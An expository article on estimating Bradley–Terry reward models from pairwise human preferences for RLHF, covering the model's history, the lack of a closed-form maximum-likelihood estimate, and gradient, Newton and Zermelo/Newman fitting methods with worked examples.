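# Fitting a reward model to pairwise human preferences when the estimate has no closed form

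## What is estimated when people compare two answers?

A reward model is a function that assigns each answer a number, its reward, with higher numbers for answers that people tend to prefer. Developers use reward models to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps, in which developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model to produce answers with a high reward. Fitting the reward model is a statistical problem much older than language models.

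Suppose a user asks a language model why the sky is blue, and the model returns two responses. Response A is 100 words long and has two everyday examples, while response B is 300 words long and has one. The user picks A. The record of this comparison consists of the prompt, the two responses and a single digit y, which is 1 because the user picked A and would be 0 if the user had picked B. The record doesn't include how good A is or how much better it is than B.

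To get numbers out of such records, statisticians suppose that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a choice depends on the difference between the two rewards. The usual version of this idea is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The logistic function σ turns any number, however large or small, into a probability between 0 and 1.

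| Reward of first minus reward of second | Chance that the first wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.37 to 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.7, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) also shows the converse, that assuming odds multiply in this way leads to the Bradley–Terry model.

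Louis Thurstone gave a psychological explanation for this randomness in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). An observer who compares the same two things on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone concluded that the impression a thing makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. In the modern form, given by Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, each reward has an independent random error added to it, and the answer with the larger sum is preferred. Errors from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) yield exactly the logistic function, while normal errors yield Thurstone's model. The choice matters little in practice because the two fitted models are usually very similar, according to Hamilton and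 colleagues.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1928 to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others. He estimated the playing strengths by maximum likelihood, which means he chose the strengths that made the actual results most probable. Glickman recounts in *Introductory note to 1928* that the field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, perhaps without knowing of Zermelo's paper. They were working on food tasting. Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons* that taste has no natural measuring scale and that tasters tire, so they judge more easily with only a few samples.

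### Rewards built from features

Features are measurable properties of an item, collected in a vector x. In the linear model the reward is the inner product θ·x, where θ is a vector of unknown weights. Because only the difference between two rewards matters, only the feature difference z = x₁ − x₂ enters the probability:

P(first wins) = σ(z·θ).

Suppose the features of the two answers about the sky are their length in hundreds of words and their number of everyday examples. Response A has x = (1, 2) and response B has x = (3, 1), so z = (−2, 1). If θ = (−0.5, 1), every extra hundred words lowers the reward by half a unit and every example raises it by one unit. Then A has reward 1.5, B has reward −0.5, z·θ = 2, and A should win 88% of the time. In a real problem nobody knows θ, so it has to be estimated from the comparisons. *Federated Linear Dueling Bandits* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025)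 sets up the choice between language-model responses in this way, with a known function that turns each response into features.

The linear model also covers Zermelo's chess problem, in which each player has a strength but no features. In this case, item i's feature vector has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Each entry of θ is then one item's reward, and z has +1 for the first item, −1 for the second and 0 for the others. The model becomes P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ). With strengths πᵢ = e^(θᵢ), this is the classical formula πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

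Bradley works through a taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 comparisons. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. Their fitted strengths are 0.519 and 0.108, which imply that variant 2 would win 83% of the time. Nobody compared variants 3 and 4 with each other, but their fitted strengths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that variant 3 would win about 62% of the time. This estimate comes from their comparisons with variants 1 and 2.

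Descriptive features extend this kind of inference to new responses. A weight on length or on examples applies to a response that nobody has read before, whereas existing comparisons give no information about a new item described only by its own indicator feature. Almost every response from a language model is new, so its developers need descriptive features, which in practice a neural network learns.

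### What comparisons cannot reveal

Adding 100 to the rewards of both A and B leaves the difference at 2 and the chance at 88%. No number of comparisons can distinguish these two sets of rewards, so a reward of 1.5 has meaning only relative to the rewards of the alternatives. Similarly, in the classical formula, multiplying every strength by the same factor leaves the chances unchanged. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) therefore treats two lists of strengths as equivalent if one is a multiple of the other, and picks the list that sums to 1. Bradley's four strengths sum to 1 for the same reason.

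In the linear model, a feature with the same value for every item has a difference of zero in every comparison, so its weight never affects a prediction. Anything else the two responses share, including the prompt, also cancels out. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, a different arbitrary constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing any prediction. The data then give no direct basis for ranking a good answer about the sky against a good answer about tax law.

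Comparisons can reveal the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one. But the scale measures how consistently people choose. A gap of one unit between two items means that people pick the better one 73% of the time.

### The likelihood and the log-loss

Take n comparisons with feature differences z₁, …, zₙ and outcomes y₁, …, yₙ. If the outcomes are independent once θ is given, the probability of the whole record is the product

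L(θ) = ∏ₜ σ(zₜ·θ)^(yₜ) · [1 − σ(zₜ·θ)]^(1−yₜ).

Each factor is the probability of what actually happened in that comparison. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and using 1 − σ(u) = σ(−u) gives the log-loss:

ℓ(θ) = −Σₜ [ yₜ log σ(zₜ·θ) + (1 − yₜ) log σ(−zₜ·θ) ].

A maximum-likelihood estimate is a θ that minimizes ℓ(θ). With the weights above, the user's choice of A adds −log 0.88, or about 0.13, to the log-loss. If the user had picked B, the same θ would have added 2.13. Confident wrong predictions add a lot to the log-loss, so minimizing it moves θ towards values that fit the choices.

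*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. In the linear case, this is standard logistic regression with z as the input and no intercept. Without an intercept, the chance that A beats B is the same whichever answer the user sees first, so the model can't account for a habit of picking the first one. Such effects are common enough that adding a term for the advantage of playing white has become standard in chess, as Glickman notes. The basic model also doesn't allow ties, but Hunter describes two extensions that do.

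### Learning while choosing the pairs

So far we have taken the comparisons as given. In many applications, an algorithm can choose which comparison to request next, and a linear dueling bandit does this while it learns θ. The name comes from slot machines. In an ordinary bandit problem the player pulls one arm and receives a numerical payoff, whereas here two arms compete and the player learns only which one won. One round goes as follows.

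1. The algorithm receives a set of items with their features, such as several responses to a new prompt.
2. It picks two of them.
3. A person chooses the better one, which gives yₜ.
4. The algorithm adds zₜ and yₜ to its record and refits θ.

Yue and Joachims (2009) introduced the problem for search engines in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. Clicks are a poor measure of how good a single list of results is, because users click on higher results whether or not they are relevant. But if an engine mixes two rankings into one list, the clicks show fairly reliably which ranking users prefer. Saha and Gopalan (2020) later studied the version with linear rewards and proved guarantees for it in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*.

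Those guarantees concern regret, the total reward lost by showing the chosen pairs instead of the best item each time. Write xₜ* for the best item available in round t, and xₜ,₁ and xₜ,₂ for the pair on show. After T rounds the regret is

R_T = Σₜ [ 2r(xₜ*) − r(xₜ,₁) − r(xₜ,₂) ].

If A (reward 1.5) is the best response and the algorithm shows A and B (reward −0.5), the loss for that round is 3 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. For a useful algorithm, the total loss over T rounds, R_T, grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

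Definitions vary a little. Saha and Gopalan use half this sum. Yue and Joachims instead add up how far the best item's probability of beating each item shown exceeds one half. Saha and Gopalan proved that, with bounded rewards, the two versions differ by no more than a constant factor. Bengs and colleagues also consider a weak regret that counts only the better item of each pair. Although this standard is laxer, they proved that its worst case still grows at least in proportion to √(dT), where d is the number of features, which is also the known lower bound for the stricter version.

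Showing A against A adds no regret under any of these definitions, but it also gives no information about θ, because z = 0 and either outcome has probability 1/2 whatever θ is. Every rule for choosing pairs has to balance low regret against gaining information.

### What the model takes for granted about people

This assumes a single θ for everyone whose choices enter the fit. Some disagreement is consistent with that assumption, since under the model the worse response sometimes wins, but systematic disagreement is a problem. If half the users see a reward difference of +2 between two responses and the other half see −2, each response wins half the time and the fitted difference is 0, as it would be if every user were indifferent. Bradley repeats a small example from the 1952 paper, in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. One diet won one of its ten comparisons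 with the first judge and seven of ten with the second. It came last in the pooled data, although it was the favourite of one of the two judges. Thurstone had already warned that pooling is safe only if the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about parts of the specimen.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on RLHF, reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. This could reflect noise or differing taste, and the disagreement alone does not show which. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that the reward stands for whatever the annotators were responding to in the answers they saw. This reading seems right, and it does not claim that human values are a single number.

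The model also assumes that preferences contain no lasting cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles can still appear by chance. If three answers are equally good and people compare each pair once, the results form a cycle one time in four. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock–paper–scissors as a counterexample to the assumption. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit assigns all three items the same reward and predicts 50% every time, although every outcome is certain. Regret also loses its meaning when preferences are cyclic, because there may be no best item to measure it against, as *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) discusses.

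The classical model describes the 4,950 pairs among a hundred items with only 99 free numbers, though each pair could have its own probability. Bradley tested this restriction on his taste-test data by comparing the model's fit with that of a model giving every pair its own probability, and found no reason to doubt the simpler one. In his experience, the classical model usually fits data on food and consumer products, and where it fails, one or more items often have a characteristic that the others lack. This is only weak evidence that it fits comparisons of language model answers, because four variants of one food differ in fewer ways than two answers to an open question, which can differ in accuracy, tone, length and much more.

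Finally, writing the likelihood as a product assumes independent errors. Thurstone considered how errors might be correlated within a single comparison. A judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens, which does little harm because the shift cancels in the difference. Contrast does more harm, because a fine specimen makes its neighbour look poorer and so exaggerates the gap. Errors can also be correlated across comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the InstructGPT models, reports that comparisons from the same labeling task were very correlated, and that shuffling them all into one dataset made a reward model overfit after a single pass. A thousand such comparisons give a less precise estimate of θ than a thousand independent ones would, even though each adds a full term to the log-loss.

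Fang and colleagues point to a related condition, that the choice of which items to compare does not depend on how good they are. A dueling bandit violates this condition by design, since it picks items that have done well so far. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that even a simple win rate may then be biased, because the number of comparisons used to calculate it depends on earlier results.

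## Why is there no formula for the maximum-likelihood estimate?

If people gave each answer a numerical score instead of choosing between two, a formula would deliver the weights θ directly. Suppose item t has features xₜ and gets the score sₜ, which equals θ·xₜ plus a random error. Ridge regression, or least squares with a ridge penalty, picks the θ that minimizes

½ Σₜ (sₜ − θ·xₜ)² + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

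The last term is the penalty, which pulls θ towards zero, more strongly for a larger λ. At the minimum the slope is zero in every direction:

Σₜ (θ·xₜ − sₜ) xₜ + λθ = 0.

This condition is linear in θ, meaning that θ appears only multiplied by known quantities. Since (θ·x)x equals xxᵀθ, where xxᵀ is the matrix of products of the features with each other, every term with θ can go on one side:

(Σₜ xₜxₜᵀ + λI) θ = Σₜ sₜxₜ, so θ = (Σₜ xₜxₜᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σₜ sₜxₜ.

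Here I is the identity matrix. If a single feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 and the corresponding scores are 2, 3 and 7, the estimate is 29/14, or about 2.07, with no penalty and 29/15, or about 1.93, with λ = 1.

Such a formula can exist even when people compare two items at a time. If users reported a number for how much better the first answer was, the same derivation would work with the feature difference z in place of x and the reported margin in place of s. Fang and colleagues place models for numerical margins in the same family as the Bradley–Terry model. The derivation no longer works when the data record only which answer won.

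### The condition for comparisons

The log-loss has a simpler form that makes the problem visible. Because log σ(u) − log σ(−u) = u and −log σ(−u) = log(1 + e^u), it equals

ℓ(θ) = Σₜ log(1 + e^(zₜ·θ)) − θ·Σₜ yₜzₜ.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, write the likelihood this way for items without descriptive features. The slope of log(1 + e^u) is σ(u), so at the minimum

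Σₜ (σ(zₜ·θ) − yₜ) zₜ = 0.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the same condition for logistic regression in general. Each term is a prediction minus an outcome, multiplied by the features, as in the least-squares condition. When each item has only its own indicator feature, the condition requires every item's expected number of wins under the fitted model to equal its actual number of wins.

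In least squares, the prediction is θ·x, so θ comes out of the sum as a common factor. Here θ is inside the logistic function σ, multiplied by a different zₜ in each term. The inverse function log(p/(1 − p)) undoes a single σ, but not a sum of several.

Take one feature, the number of everyday examples in an answer, and three comparisons.

| Extra examples in the first answer (z) | Outcome (y) |
|---|---|
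| 1 | 1 (first wins) |
| 2 | 0 (second wins) |
| 3 | 1 (first wins) |

The outcomes contribute Σyz = 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, and the condition becomes

σ(θ) + 2σ(2θ) + 3σ(3θ) = 4.

We can't rearrange the equation to get θ alone on one side, but we can find it quickly by trying values. The left side is 3 at θ = 0, about 4.54 at θ = 0.5 and about 3.999 at θ = 0.3, so the root is about 0.3005. Each extra example therefore adds about 0.3 units of reward, and the fitted chances that the first answer wins are 57%, 65% and 71%.

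Those chances add up to 1.93 expected wins for the first answer, but it won twice. *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows that the two totals would have to agree if the model had an intercept. This model has none, and the totals agree only after each comparison is weighted by its z.

A ridge penalty adds λθ to the left side of the condition. Least squares still has a closed-form solution with this term, because the term is linear in θ like the rest of the equation. Here, the penalty makes θ appear both inside and outside exponentials, so there is generally no formula even for problems that would have one without the penalty.

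### Two items, and graphs without loops

Some comparison problems do have a formula. If there are only two items, every comparison has z = 1 once the same item is always listed first, and the condition says that n·σ(θ) equals the number of wins. Applying the inverse of σ gives

θ = log(wins / losses).

An item that wins three of four comparisons has an estimated advantage of log 3, or about 1.10. If it wins all four, the ratio of wins to losses has a zero in the denominator, so there is no finite estimate.

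The formula extends to larger sets of items when the comparison graph has no loops. This graph has a point for each item and an edge between any two items that people compared. Suppose A beats B three times out of four, B beats C three times out of four, and nobody compares A with C. The reward difference between A and B affects the likelihood of only the first four results, and the difference between B and C affects only the other four. We can therefore fit each difference separately, and each is log 3. Their sum puts A above C by log 9, so A should beat C 90% of the time.

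Now suppose people also compare A with C four times, and each wins twice. These results alone would put the reward difference between A and C at 0, but the other two edges imply log 9, so no set of rewards fits all three edges exactly. The maximum-likelihood estimate is a compromise, with A about 0.34 above B and B about 0.34 above C. Under this estimate, A beats B 58% of the time and C 67% of the time, while the observed rates were 75% and 50%. A's expected total over its eight comparisons is still five wins, the same as its actual total.

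The same argument works with descriptive features if the distinct feature differences z are linearly independent and each occurs with at least one win and one loss. Each z·θ can then equal the log of its win-to-loss ratio, and solving the resulting linear equations gives θ. This requires at least as many features as distinct comparisons, which is rare when almost every response is new.

Adding log-ratios can also help solve larger problems. If a single pair links two groups of items, an analyst can fit each group separately and use that pair's log-ratio to set the distance between the groups. Without a penalty, this gives the exact joint estimate. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, used several linking pairs and averaged the shifts they implied. In simulations with two fully compared groups, the combined estimate was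 more stable than a single penalized fit to all the data, and its largest error was similar or smaller.

### When the condition is a polynomial

The three-comparison problem looks as though some cleverer algebra might solve it. With whole-number features, the condition does become a polynomial. Write w = e^θ, so that σ(kθ) = wᵏ/(1 + wᵏ). Clearing the fractions gives

2w⁵ − w⁴ + w³ − 3w² + w − 4 = 0.

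The polynomial's only positive root is about 1.3505, whose logarithm is about 0.3005. Formulas using only arithmetic and nth roots exist for the roots of all polynomials up to degree four, but not for all polynomials of degree five. Galois theory rules out such a formula for this one because it doesn't factor modulo 5, and modulo 11 it splits into two linear factors and a cubic that doesn't factor. So the estimate can lack a formula of this kind even with one parameter and three comparisons.

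Algebraists measure this difficulty by counting the complex solutions of the likelihood equations for typical data, a count called the maximum likelihood degree. *The Maximum Likelihood Degree* treats the estimate as an algebraic function of the data and studies how large its degree can be. If the degree is one, the estimate is a ratio of polynomials in the data, as *Beyond Linear Algebra* (2021) explains. The two-item problem has degree one, because w is wins divided by losses. *Discrete Statistical Models with Rational Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Duarte, Marigliano and Sturmfels, 2019) characterizes all discrete models of degree one.

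For general real features, the condition can't be turned into a polynomial equation. If one comparison has z = 1 and another has z = √2, the condition contains both w and w raised to the power √2, and no substitution makes both exponents whole numbers. Such an equation is called transcendental. Rounding the features to two decimals would give a polynomial, because every exponent would be a whole multiple of 0.01, but its degree could easily be in the hundreds.

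### What a learner has to store

The lack of a formula also affects memory. To update a least-squares estimate, a learner needs only the matrix Σxxᵀ and the vector Σsx. When a new score arrives, the learner adds one term to each and can then discard the score. With ten features, the matrix and vector together contain 65 distinct numbers, however many scores have arrived.

For comparisons, one of the two terms in the log-loss is just as convenient, because the outcomes enter it only through the vector Σyz. The other term, Σ log(1 + e^(z·θ)), doesn't contain the outcomes, but computing it at a new θ requires every individual z. Limpoco, Faes and Hens (2024), in *Federated mixed effects logistic regression based on one-time shared summary statistics*, faced this problem when they wanted hospitals to share totals instead of patient records. The first part of the likelihood requires only totals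 from the data, but the logarithm and exponential in the second prevent the individual records from being separated from the parameter.

A second dataset shows that the least-squares totals are not enough. Suppose people compare answers that differ by one example fourteen times, and the answer with more examples wins eight times. Listing that answer second in four of its wins, so that z = −1 and y = 0 there, changes nothing about the estimate. The totals are then

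Σz = 6, Σz² = 14 and Σyz = 4,

exactly as in the three-comparison dataset. But the estimate is now log(8/6), or about 0.288, instead of 0.3005. No rule that sees only these three totals can give both answers.

The data can be summarized exactly when the same comparisons recur. All comparisons with the same z need only one count of wins and one of losses, and Limpoco and colleagues note that logistic data with only categorical predictors can be reduced to counts in this way. Bradley's 372 taste comparisons involved at most five different pairs, so ten counts would replace the whole record. Counting saves little for language-model responses, because a table of counts for pairs that occur once is as long as the original data.

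The alternative is to approximate. Near zero, log(1 + e^u) is close to log 2 + u/2 + u²/8. Putting this quadratic into the log-loss makes the condition linear again, and for a single feature the solution is

θ ≈ 4 Σ(y − ½)z / Σz².

Both datasets above then give 4/14, or about 0.286. This is very close for the dataset of fourteen comparisons and about 5% too low for the dataset of three, where the feature differences are larger and the quadratic fits less well.

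*PASS-GLM* (Huggins, Adams and Broderick, 2017) develops this idea with polynomials chosen to be accurate over a whole interval. The fit then needs only one pass through the data, instead of one at every step. Higher degrees improve the approximation, but degree four doesn't work for logistic regression, because the approximate likelihood grows without limit as θ does. The next usable degree after two is six, which raises the number of terms from 66 to 8,008 when there are ten features.

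Limpoco and colleagues found that even a reasonable-looking polynomial could move the peak of the likelihood. They therefore used the shared totals to construct artificial records with matching means, variances and higher moments, and fitted an ordinary logistic model to those records. The lack of a formula also changes how separate learners cooperate. Huang and colleagues point out that learners with numerical rewards can pool a matrix and a vector, whereas their dueling learners exchange gradients (slopes of the log-loss).

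### Would another link function help?

For any link function F that turns a reward difference into a probability, setting the slope of the log-loss to zero gives

Σₜ [yₜ − F(uₜ)] · F′(uₜ) / [F(uₜ)(1 − F(uₜ))] · zₜ = 0, with uₜ = zₜ·θ.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a general version of this equation that also lets the analyst choose other weights. The logistic function is unusual in that F′ = F(1 − F), so the fraction equals 1 and drops out.

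The probit link, from Thurstone's normal errors, sets F(u) to the area under the standard bell curve to the left of u. The fraction no longer cancels, so each outcome gets a weight that depends on θ, and Σyz is no longer an adequate summary of the outcomes. Finding the probit estimate for the three comparisons again requires a numerical search, which gives about 0.189. This estimate is smaller than the logistic one because probit rewards use a different scale, but the predicted chances of winning are within half a percentage point of the logistic ones.

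A linear link, F(u) = ½ + u, looks more promising. Least squares on the choices then gives

θ = (Σₜ zₜzₜᵀ)⁻¹ Σₜ (yₜ − ½)zₜ,

which is 1/14, or about 0.071, for the three comparisons. But this model predicts that an answer with eight extra examples would win 107% of the time. Cutting the predictions off at 0 and 1 would avoid impossible values, but it would also make the model nonlinear and declare some outcomes certain.

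The linear link doesn't give a formula for maximum likelihood either. The fraction in the general condition still depends on θ, and the three comparisons give the quadratic 36θ² + 10θ − 1 = 0, with an estimate of 0.078 instead of 0.071. Each additional comparison with a new z typically raises the degree by one, so six comparisons would again give a polynomial of degree five. The formula came from replacing maximum likelihood with least squares, which the linear link made easy.

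*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses the log-loss because its learner observes rewards only through preferences, which rules out standard least squares. Minimizing the squared differences between y and σ(z·θ) would keep the logistic function, but it would still give no formula and would lose the convexity that makes the log-loss easy to minimize.

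### No formula, but an easy problem

That property is convexity: a straight line between any two points on the graph of the log-loss never runs below the graph. To prove it, differentiate the condition once more. The matrix of second derivatives is

Σₜ σ′(zₜ·θ) zₜzₜᵀ, where σ′ = σ(1 − σ) is the slope of the logistic function.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, give the term that each comparison contributes to it. For any direction v, the curvature of the log-loss along v is

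Σₜ σ′(zₜ·θ) (zₜ·v)².

σ′ is always positive and a square is never negative, so the log-loss never curves downwards in any direction. Any point where its gradient is zero is therefore a global minimum. If the feature differences also span the feature space, at least one square is positive for each nonzero v, so the log-loss has at most one minimum. In the three-comparison problem, the curvature at the root is about 3.01.

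Convexity doesn't guarantee that a minimum exists. If the first answer had won all three comparisons, the condition would require σ(θ) + 2σ(2θ) + 3σ(3θ) = 6, but the left side only approaches 6 as θ grows and never reaches it. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in θ. For a neural network that learns its own features, the log-loss is still convex in the reward differences but generally not in the network's weights.

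When a finite minimum exists, the lack of a formula causes little trouble. The root of the three-comparison problem lies between 0 and 0.5, and halving that interval twenty times would locate it to within a millionth. Even the closed form for two items needs a logarithm, which a computer also approximates. For larger problems, Li and colleagues report that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) passes through the data. Making the error a thousand times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of passes, but each pass must read all the comparisons.

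## How is the estimate computed from a fixed set of comparisons?

Without a formula, an algorithm has to start from a guess for θ and improve it step by step. Because the log-loss is convex, every method that converges gives the same estimate when there is a single finite minimum. The methods differ in how much computation each step requires and how many steps they take.

### Gradient descent

Gradient descent moves θ in the direction in which the log-loss falls fastest. The gradient is the left side of the optimality condition,

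∇ℓ(θ) = Σₜ (σ(zₜ·θ) − yₜ) zₜ,

or predicted minus observed, times z. The update is θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ), where η is the step size. Suppose the model gives the first answer a 65% chance of winning and it loses. That comparison adds 0.65z to the gradient, so the update subtracts a multiple of z from θ, which lowers the first answer's predicted chance. With n comparisons and d features, one step takes on the order of nd multiplications.

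A safe step size follows from the shape of the logistic function. Its slope σ′ = σ(1 − σ) is never more than 1/4, so the curvature of the log-loss along any unit vector v is at most ¼ Σₜ(zₜ·v)². Let L be the largest value of this bound over all directions, which is a quarter of the largest eigenvalue of Σzzᵀ. The log-loss then stays below a parabola with curvature L, and so

ℓ(θ − η∇ℓ) ≤ ℓ(θ) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇ℓ‖².

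The loss falls at every step if η is below 2/L. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (Meng, Goujaud and colleagues, 2025) starts from this classical guarantee. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L.

In the dataset of three comparisons (z = 1, 2, 3 and y = 1, 0, 1), Σz² = 14, so L = 14/4 = 3.5. At θ = 0 every prediction is 1/2 and the gradient is 3 − 4 = −1. With η = 1/3.5, the first step moves θ to 0.286, and the next two move it to 0.298 and 0.300. Near the minimum the curvature is about 3.01, so each step shrinks the error to 1 − 3.01/3.5, or 14%, of its previous size. Numerical analysts call this linear convergence because the number of correct digits grows in proportion to the number of steps.

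Progress can be much slower with several features, because the steepest direction limits the step size and the algorithm has to run until it converges along the flattest one. If an analyst records the length of an answer in words instead of hundreds of words, the curvature along that feature grows 10,000-fold. The safe step shrinks by a similar factor, but the weight on everyday examples still has to change by the same amount. Putting the features on similar scales first avoids this problem.

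The curvature at the solution, λ*, is often smaller than the worst case, L, so a larger step can work near the solution, where any step below 2/λ* converges. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and Cao, 2024) shows that this guarantee does not extend to distant starts. With one feature, steps below 1/λ* always reach the solution, but for every step size between 1/λ* and 2/λ* there is a dataset on which the algorithm can cycle forever. With more features, cycles can occur even below 1/λ*.

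Those datasets contain a few examples that are far larger than the rest, as a comparison between a very long answer and a very short one might be. The 2025 paper shows that giving all examples the same length removes the cycles with one feature, but not with two or more. The new counterexamples are extremely lopsided, and such data may be rare in practice, but 1/L is safe without checking for it.

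### Newton's method

Newton's method uses the actual curvature at the current θ instead of a worst-case bound. With the information matrix H = Σσ′(zₜ·θ)zₜzₜᵀ, the update is

θ_new = θ − H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ).

This turns out to be a least-squares problem. Write pₜ = σ(zₜ·θ) for the current prediction and wₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) for its slope. Multiplying the update by H and collecting terms gives

θ_new = (Σₜ wₜzₜzₜᵀ)⁻¹ Σₜ wₜsₜzₜ, where sₜ = zₜ·θ + (yₜ − pₜ)/wₜ.

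This is the closed form for numerical scores, except that each comparison has a weight wₜ and an artificial score sₜ replaces the reported one. Each step has a formula, but the weights and artificial scores depend on θ, so the algorithm must recompute them and solve again each time θ changes. The method is therefore also called iteratively reweighted least squares.

At θ = 0 every weight is 1/4 and every artificial score is 2 for a win or −2 for a loss. The first step on the three comparisons is then (2 − 4 + 6)/14, or 0.286, the same value that the quadratic approximation gave earlier. The second step uses these numbers:

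| z | y | Predicted chance p | Weight w | Artificial score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.571 | 0.245 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.639 | 0.231 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.702 | 0.209 | 2.28 |

Weighted least squares on this table gives 0.3004, and one more round gives 0.3005. The errors show how different the two methods are:

| Step | Gradient descent | Error | Newton's method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
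| 1 | 0.286 | 0.015 | 0.286 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.298 | 0.002 | 0.3004 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.0003 | 0.3005 | 0.000000005 |

Close to the solution, the error after each Newton step is roughly proportional to the square of the previous error, so the number of correct digits about doubles with each step. Gradient descent needs nine steps to match the accuracy that Newton's method reaches in three. Measuring length in words or hundreds of words also makes no difference to the convergence of Newton's method, because the inverse of H cancels the change of units.

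Newton's method requires more computation per step. Building H takes on the order of nd² operations, and solving the equations takes on the order of d³. This is negligible for ten features, but with 10,000 features H has 100 million entries and solving the equations takes around 10¹² operations. For models with one parameter per item, Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, describes Newton's method as typically the fastest option when there are few items and impractical when there are many.

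Full Newton steps can also fail from a bad starting point. If we start the three-comparison problem at θ = 3, the model is nearly certain of every outcome and the log-loss is almost a straight line there, with a slope of 1.95 and a curvature of only 0.056. Newton's method then jumps by 35 units, to about −32, where the curvature is so close to zero that the next jump is enormous. Gradient descent from the same point moves to 2.44 and continues downward. The usual remedy is to halve a Newton step until it reduces the log-loss enough.

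### One strength per item

When each item has its own parameter and no other features, the optimality condition leads to simpler updates that need no step size and no matrix. With strengths πᵢ = e^(θᵢ) as before, and wᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j, the balance of actual and expected wins becomes

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ) πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

Zermelo took the πᵢ in the numerator out of the sum and divided:

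πᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ [(wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)/(πᵢ + πⱼ)].

The right side still contains πᵢ, so the equation doesn't give πᵢ directly, but an algorithm can evaluate the right side at the current strengths to get new ones and repeat. Each step multiplies an item's strength by the ratio of its actual wins to its expected wins, so the strength increases if the item has won more often than expected.

Newman's method groups the same terms differently. Subtracting the terms for i's own wins from both sides of the condition leaves

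Σⱼ wᵢⱼ πⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) = πᵢ Σⱼ wⱼᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ),

which gives the update

πᵢ ← Σⱼ [wᵢⱼπⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)].

*On rankings in multiplayer games* (Coyette, Modera and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two derivations side by side. They differ only in which two of three terms they combine. Newman's update multiplies πᵢ by another ratio. The numerator sums, over i's wins, the probability that i would have lost, and the denominator sums, over i's losses, the probability that i would have won. Surprising wins therefore raise i's strength a lot, while expected wins barely change it.

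In the earlier example, A beat B in three of four comparisons, B beat C in three of four, and A and C each won two of their four. The maximum-likelihood estimate puts A above C by 0.69. Suppose Zermelo's and Newman's methods both start with equal strengths and update A, then B, then C in each pass. Zermelo's method gives a gap between A and C of 0.44 after one pass and 0.59 after two, while Newman's gives 0.63 and 0.69.

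The new method's advantage over Zermelo's grows with the size of the problem. Newman simulated 50,000 games among 1,000 players and counted passes until every player's chance of beating an average player was within a millionth of its final value. Zermelo's method took 1,270 passes on average and the new one took 12. On 247,531 judgements of which of two photographed people looked older, Zermelo's method took 911 passes and the new one took 22. The gain was smallest on American football, where they took 49 and 15. A pass takes about the same time in either method, in proportion to the number of compared pairs, so these ratios are a fair guide to running time.

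A similar rearrangement works for rankings of more than two items. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) reports speed-ups of roughly 5 to 400 times on real and synthetic data. But neither Zermelo's nor Newman's update works directly with general descriptive features, because a weight on a feature such as length affects every answer and can no longer be factored out of the sum.

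### Why the order of updates matters

Newman's experiments updated the strengths one at a time, using each new value immediately in the calculation for the next item. Computing all the new strengths from the old ones and then replacing them together is easier to spread over many processors. The choice makes little difference for Zermelo's method, but it can determine whether Newman's method works at all.

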